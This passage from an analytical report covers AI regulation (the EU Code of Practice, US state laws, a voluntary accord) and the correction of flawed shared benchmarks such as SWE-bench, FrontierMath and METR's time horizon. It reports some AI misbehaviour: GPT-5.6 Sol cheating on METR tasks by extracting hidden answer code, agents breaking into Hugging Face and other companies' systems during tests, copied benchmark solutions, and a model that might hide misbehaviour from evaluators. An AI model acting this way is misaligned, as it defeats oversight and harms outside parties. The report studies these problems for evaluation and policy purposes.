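The act does not list the protocols or tools that qualify. A developer can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office chaired the groups that wrote it. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts, and the leading developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

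Some of the experts had also advised other governments. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and is the first-named author on the report that Newsom commissioned. The same small circle of advisers therefore helped shape both the European and Californian rules, as the theory of epistemic communities would predict.

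The code's safety chapter broadly resembles company policies. Signatories write a framework, define levels of risk, test their models against those levels and decide whether to proceed. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, which contains much of the same information as a system card. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three are also central to the American state laws.

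An earlier draft listed large-scale discrimination among the required risks, but the chairs made it optional in the third draft, and some members of the European Parliament objected. Several companies had argued for lighter duties, but the drafts do not show whose comments persuaded the chairs.

The code goes further than most company frameworks on outside testing. Signatories must use independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions: when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but developers may get the least outside scrutiny in the areas with the fewest experts.

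Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that its methods are adequate.

### Who decides what is state of the art

A regulator can apply a phrase like "state of the art" fairly easily if experts agree on the best method. If they disagree, the people who write the protocols in effect decide what the law requires. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani points out that an evaluation can determine whom a rule covers or can be the duty itself. For example, a rule could require extra safeguards from developers whose AI agents score highly on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks that the network of institutes used, or it could just require developers to run Cybench and report the score. In both cases, the people who chose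 the tasks would influence the law without holding public office.

Bommasani gives biosecurity as an example of a subject with no evaluation that experts generally accept. For instance, an official deciding whether the DNA-screening test was state of the art would find that Anthropic plans to drop it, while SecureBio has used a similar one.

Article 55 also requires protocols that are both standardised and up to date, which is difficult because tests quickly become outdated. A developer could fully follow the government network's guidance on automated tests and still learn little about whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

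Bommasani wants NeurIPS to organise a process in which researchers would try to agree on which evaluations are valid and reliable, what they cost, and where no good evaluation exists. Legislators would still decide how much expense to impose on companies. The process would involve many more people than drafting a typical protocol does, so a few evaluators would have less control over what the law means.

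One objection is that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that deciding which tests to trust is a scientific question. Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they reached a consensus, and that people with opposite views on AI's dangers can still agree that better measurement is needed. This reply is convincing for methods of measurement but less so for thresholds, which depend partly on how much risk people will accept.

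NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in what the law requires. Bommasani thinks the conference could handle this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. Those rules can exclude a reviewer with a personal connection to one paper, but a large share of the field may have a stake in a decision about evaluations.

Bommasani uses the climate panel as his model, but he acknowledges criticism that its search for consensus favours outcomes scientists can estimate numerically and may play down more extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process might produce good standards for routine tests and leave out the dangers that Article 55 was meant to address. The process would still help regulators if its participants stated clearly which questions they had failed to settle.

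### A voluntary accord and the first year of enforcement

In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Like the Illinois law, the accord uses outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that refuses to publish its audit, whereas a company that abandons the accord mainly risks harm to its reputation and its relations with the White House.

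The accord had an effect sooner than the Illinois audits will. OpenAI cited it in November when it announced its first embedded assessments, more than a year before the audits begin. A voluntary agreement can start at once because companies accept only the terms they like, but that also means it may require little of them.

Newsom and the major AI companies have called for national rules, but federal legislation was still stalled in September, MLex reports. All three state laws allow a developer to meet at least some of its duties by following federal requirements that the state considers equivalent, but Illinois will accept them only if they include outside audits.

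Of the three laws, only California's was in force during 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how states will enforce them. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information will be anonymous and combined, so readers may be unable to tell which developers were involved.

The first reports may also leave out some serious events. California's law generally counts an incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not qualify, because breaking into another company's systems is not enough by itself. Legislators narrowed the definition to meet objections to the bill, before any developer had publicly disclosed such an attack.

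## How errors in shared evaluation methods are found and corrected

When a developer, a government institute and an auditor rely on the same test, a fault in it misleads all of them. In 2026, evaluators publicly corrected or abandoned several widely used methods, mostly tests of coding and mathematics, where people can usually tell whether an answer is right. These cases are the best available evidence on whether organisations that adopt an evaluation method learn from its results or only copy one another.

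### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model reads the existing code and a user's report of a problem, then writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests from the project's own fix.

Some tests in the original 2023 version of SWE-bench rejected correct solutions. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers across the industry adopted it, and it became standard to report a score on it with a new model. OpenAI also tracks coding progress under its Preparedness Framework, so a faulty score could affect a safety decision.

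The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The company picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

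The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and models that scored 81% would have had almost no room to improve.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included relevant material. In one case, its reasoning referred to a software release that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. Models from all three companies could reproduce parts of some original solutions or problem descriptions, so a high score could reflect memorization as well as skill.

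On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to the newer test. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that models were approaching the ceiling of earlier benchmarks and that developers were shifting to Pro. These were good reasons to look for a new test, but they did not show that Pro was sound.

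A critic posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement. With help from Claude, the critic had checked 100 random tasks and found that many tests barely examined the feature they were meant to test. One set of tests required a wrong answer because the project's developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark used their tests from before they noticed the mistake. A reader later commented that they had audited the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The reader had reported this to the maintainers but received no reply.

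OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. Its software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts OpenAI's recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the 445 unflagged tasks received no detailed review.

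The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the roughly 30% of tasks that were broken had all been unsolvable, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Lenient tests and copying both help explain this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark because of this copying before OpenAI's retraction.

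OpenAI did not recommend another successor. It now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were written only to check a particular change.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of the set. A model submits its answer as a short program, and software scores the result as right or wrong.

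Epoch AI at first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but allowed for 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). In May 2026, Epoch warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

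Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher after the correction to FrontierMath, but their rankings stayed similar. The earlier scores were therefore roughly right for comparing models, but they understated how capable the models were in mathematics.

In an October analysis, Epoch found that AI models had between them solved 57% of the problems in the three easier tiers at least once, and it guessed that about 20% were too hard for AI. It later found that only about 57% of the problems in those tiers had needed no correction. The match may be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem. But some of the problems that seemed too hard for AI probably had wrong answers in the key.

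Secrecy kept FrontierMath's problems out of training data, but it also meant that few people could check them. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that a reader noticed a meaningless formula in the first public example, and that the problem's author confirmed the error. Apparently nobody had reported it before. Epoch AI also found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, according to its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Finding out how common faults were required a systematic review rather than individual corrections, and such a review became easier as AI models got better at mathematics.

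Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark has no answer key and instead asks for Lean proofs of 68 open conjectures. Lean is a language that lets software check every step of a proof, but people still have to check that the Lean version of each conjecture matches what mathematicians mean by it. Epoch used AI to translate 18 of the conjectures and warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* that there may be errors.

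### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long a task a model can handle. It estimates how long each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, would take a human expert, and lets the model attempt each one several times. It then fits this curve:

P(success) = Λ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and Λ is the same logistic function as in the statistical test for diffusion. When t equals h, the expression inside Λ is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR therefore calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

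METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025 and corrected a mistake in it a year later. When fitting curves of each model's success rate against task length, METR had penalized large values of β, which sets the steepness of the curve, and this made the curves too flat. For the strongest models, which succeed at most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR did not say who noticed the mistake.

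Other uncertainties are larger than the mistake was. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to show it solving every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better. This happened because the curve no longer had to be flat to account for odd failures on easy tasks. With the original results, leaving out publicly available tasks reduced the horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

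Outsiders can investigate such problems because METR publishes its code and data. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is one outsider's re-analysis of the data, and a statistician who works with METR agreed with part of its method. METR also tried an alternative curve that another outsider proposed. This is learning in the strict sense, since METR examined what happened when other people applied a different method. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the original researchers that many people overstate the measure's precision.

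In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
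| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the most generous scoring rule, its time horizon would be more than 20 times as long. No scoring rule solves the problem, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly.

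METR (2026) did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but because its own test had failed, the independent evaluator had to rely on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

### Faults in a shared supplier

A good test can still do harm if someone sets it up badly. In 2026, models from more than one developer reached the systems of outside companies during tests that the developers ran with the same contractor. Developers share contractors because few firms can do this work, but a contractor that makes a mistake may repeat it for every client. The developer and the contractor might also each assume that the other has checked the set-up.

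A shared contractor can also correct a fault for all its clients at once, if somebody notices it and tells the others. Confidentiality agreements may slow this down, since the contractor may not be free to disclose an embarrassing incident and the developer has little reason to publicise it.

### Weaknesses across many benchmarks

The faults in these tests are not unusual. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Twenty-nine experts examined whether each benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety, and concluded that very few evaluated AI capabilities rigorously.

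An automated summary, Paper Notes' *Measuring What Matters*, gives more detailed figures, which may contain errors. It reports that about half the papers had a weakness in at least one aspect of validity, that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used only real-world tasks, and that 81.3% scored answers by exact match. Exact matching takes few resources and is repeatable, but it marks a correct answer as wrong if the answer key contains an error or the model writes the answer in another form.

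The review covers published academic benchmarks, so its percentages may not apply to the private tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities. Those tests could be better, because developers can afford expert help, or worse, because fewer outsiders see them.

### When scores become competitive signals

Even a test without errors can become misleading once developers compete on it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers, investors, customers and a regulator react to benchmark scores. The simulation covers 40 months and has six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Either language models or fixed rules make the organisations' decisions, depending on the run. The developers cannot see exactly which abilities a benchmark rewards, so they infer them from their scores and invest accordingly.

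The researchers measured the gap between each published score and how well the model served the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. They tested whether private test questions, a common remedy for contamination, would narrow this gap. In the runs with language models, private questions narrowed it on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

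The gap can widen because private questions may reward a slightly different mix of abilities. The resulting change in the score is:

change = Σ (ability × (private weight − public weight))

Suppose a model scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.5 on knowledge. A public clinical test that weights reasoning at 35% and knowledge at 65% would score it 0.605. If the private questions weighted the two equally, the score would rise to 0.65, although the model would be no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because many other benchmarks rewarded it, so this kind of shift inflated their scores.

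When the private questions had the same weights as the public ones, the gap did not consistently widen. This supports the explanation within the simulation, but Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves and present the results as hypotheses about real markets. The results also depend on which customers are counted. When the researchers counted only those who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed from a narrower gap to a wider one or the reverse. The simulation leaves out developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score brings extra restrictions as well as prestige.

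OpenAI's move to SWE-bench Pro reduced contamination, but the new benchmark had serious faults of its own. Those faults are a reason to check a replacement as carefully as the test it replaces.

### Learning or copying

The record of who found each fault, and how long it took, is uneven:

| Method | Time until the correction | Who reported faults | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18 months after publication | OpenAI, which had created it | SWE-bench Pro |
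| SWE-bench Pro | About five months after OpenAI recommended it | An outsider within a day, later OpenAI | No single successor |
| FrontierMath | Eight months after Epoch allowed for 10% errors | Epoch, and an outsider for one public problem | A corrected version |
| Time horizon | About a year after publication | METR | Revised estimates |

The organisations responsible for a method learned from its results, though often late. There is less evidence that other adopters learned. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because of its own findings, whereas the Center for AI Safety had adopted it partly because developers were adopting it. Many developers reported SWE-bench Verified scores for a year and a half, but like later adoptions in an information cascade, their use of it provided no evidence that its tests worked.

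An error also seems to spread faster than its correction. OpenAI's recommendation reached the whole industry at once, while a forum post and an unanswered message to the maintainers apparently changed little. The critics had identified real faults, so the delay in correcting them is better explained by who reported them, or by how few people were paying attention, than by a lack of evidence.

### Whether the experts withdrew

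Haas expects experts to withdraw their advice when they find anomalies that their causal beliefs can't explain. OpenAI did this only partly in February. It gave up one benchmark but kept the assumption that tests from open-source projects can measure coding ability, since SWE-bench Pro also used such tests. In July it rejected that approach and had no replacement to recommend, which is much closer to what Haas describes.

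Epoch repaired FrontierMath without withdrawing it. Haas's criterion did not require withdrawal, because the errors had not undermined the basic belief behind the benchmark, that models better at mathematics would score higher. Epoch also warned readers about the errors a month before corrected scores were available.

METR's correction in March was a similar repair. In June, METR came closer to withdrawal when it refused to endorse any time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it then judged the model's risk by other means. The equivalent for developers that share a contractor would be to stop using the faulty set-up until someone had checked it.

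No organisation in these cases questioned the wider policy of basing safety decisions on evaluations. The faults did not require them to, so the cases cannot show whether evaluators would abandon the policy if there were evidence against it.

### A healthy community or interested parties

These retractions can be read optimistically as experts correcting themselves. OpenAI publicly criticised a benchmark it had created, admitted that its models had seen some of the answers, and then retracted its advice about the benchmark's successor. Epoch reported an error rate several times its earlier estimate, and METR lowered some of its best-known figures. Groups that cared only about their reputations could have replaced these tests quietly.

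The opposing reading is that interested parties are auditing themselves, and how they chose what to audit gives it some support. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed. This approach can find tests that are too strict, which make models look worse than they are, but it will miss lenient tests that models pass easily. The outsider who took a random sample of SWE-bench Pro found that leniency was the most common fault. OpenAI's second audit did look for lenient tests, but the engineers found them in 9.4% of the tasks, while the researchers and their AI agents found them in 4.1%.

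OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath raises a related concern. A comment in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a developer can gain from private access to a good test even if it never trains on the problems, because it can measure which changes improve its models. But there is some evidence that OpenAI's score was not distorted. Among the hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of those Epoch had held out to detect over-fitting, compared with 18% of the others.

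METR's dependence on developers for access can also give developers some control over what it publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

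Evaluators correct faults once they find them, but they look hardest for errors that make their own results worse, so they probably find more of those than of errors that make their results better. An auditor with no stake in the scores, working from a random sample of tasks, would be more likely to find both kinds.

### Why tests for rare catastrophic harm get less feedback

Errors in coding tests are easier to correct than errors in bioweapons evaluations. Anyone can run a program to see if it works, and millions of people use AI to write code, so a badly wrong score soon conflicts with their experience. Nobody can check a bioweapons evaluation against a real attack, few people are qualified to judge the tasks, and developers keep many of them secret for good reason.

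Developers also have different incentives to look for errors in coding benchmarks and in dangerous-capability tests. A developer that scores poorly on a coding benchmark wants to know whether the test is at fault, because rivals and customers see the score. OpenAI looked for correct answers that were wrongly rejected in SWE-bench Verified. Developers have the least reason to look for this kind of fault in a weapons test, because it makes the model look safer and may let them avoid expensive safeguards.

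Ruling out rare dangerous behaviour requires very large samples. If a model has a probability p of behaving dangerously in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials with no dangerous behaviour. The trials must also represent the situations the model will meet in use, so repeating a few tasks thousands of times is not enough.

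Small faults in a test also matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the automatic grader raises a false alarm in 1 trial in 1,000. In 30,000 trials, the evaluator should expect 3 real failures and 30 false ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives similar reasons for not publishing a time horizon at 99% reliability. The estimate would need many more tasks, and broken tasks would distort it more.

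Errors are also harder to find when a model recognises a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could be safer or just better at avoiding detection. METR thinks an evaluator could not tell which with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

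Evaluators can get feedback on parts of a dangerous-capability test. Laboratory trials show whether novices can carry out harmless versions of a procedure, and biologists can check whether an automatic grader recognises a workable design. A check of this kind led Anthropic to plan to drop its DNA-screening evaluation. Such checks improve the measurement of a particular skill, but they do not show how much that skill would raise the chance of a catastrophe. Banks could compare their risk models with daily results and still misjudged the largest losses, and evaluators of catastrophic AI risks have far less evidence.
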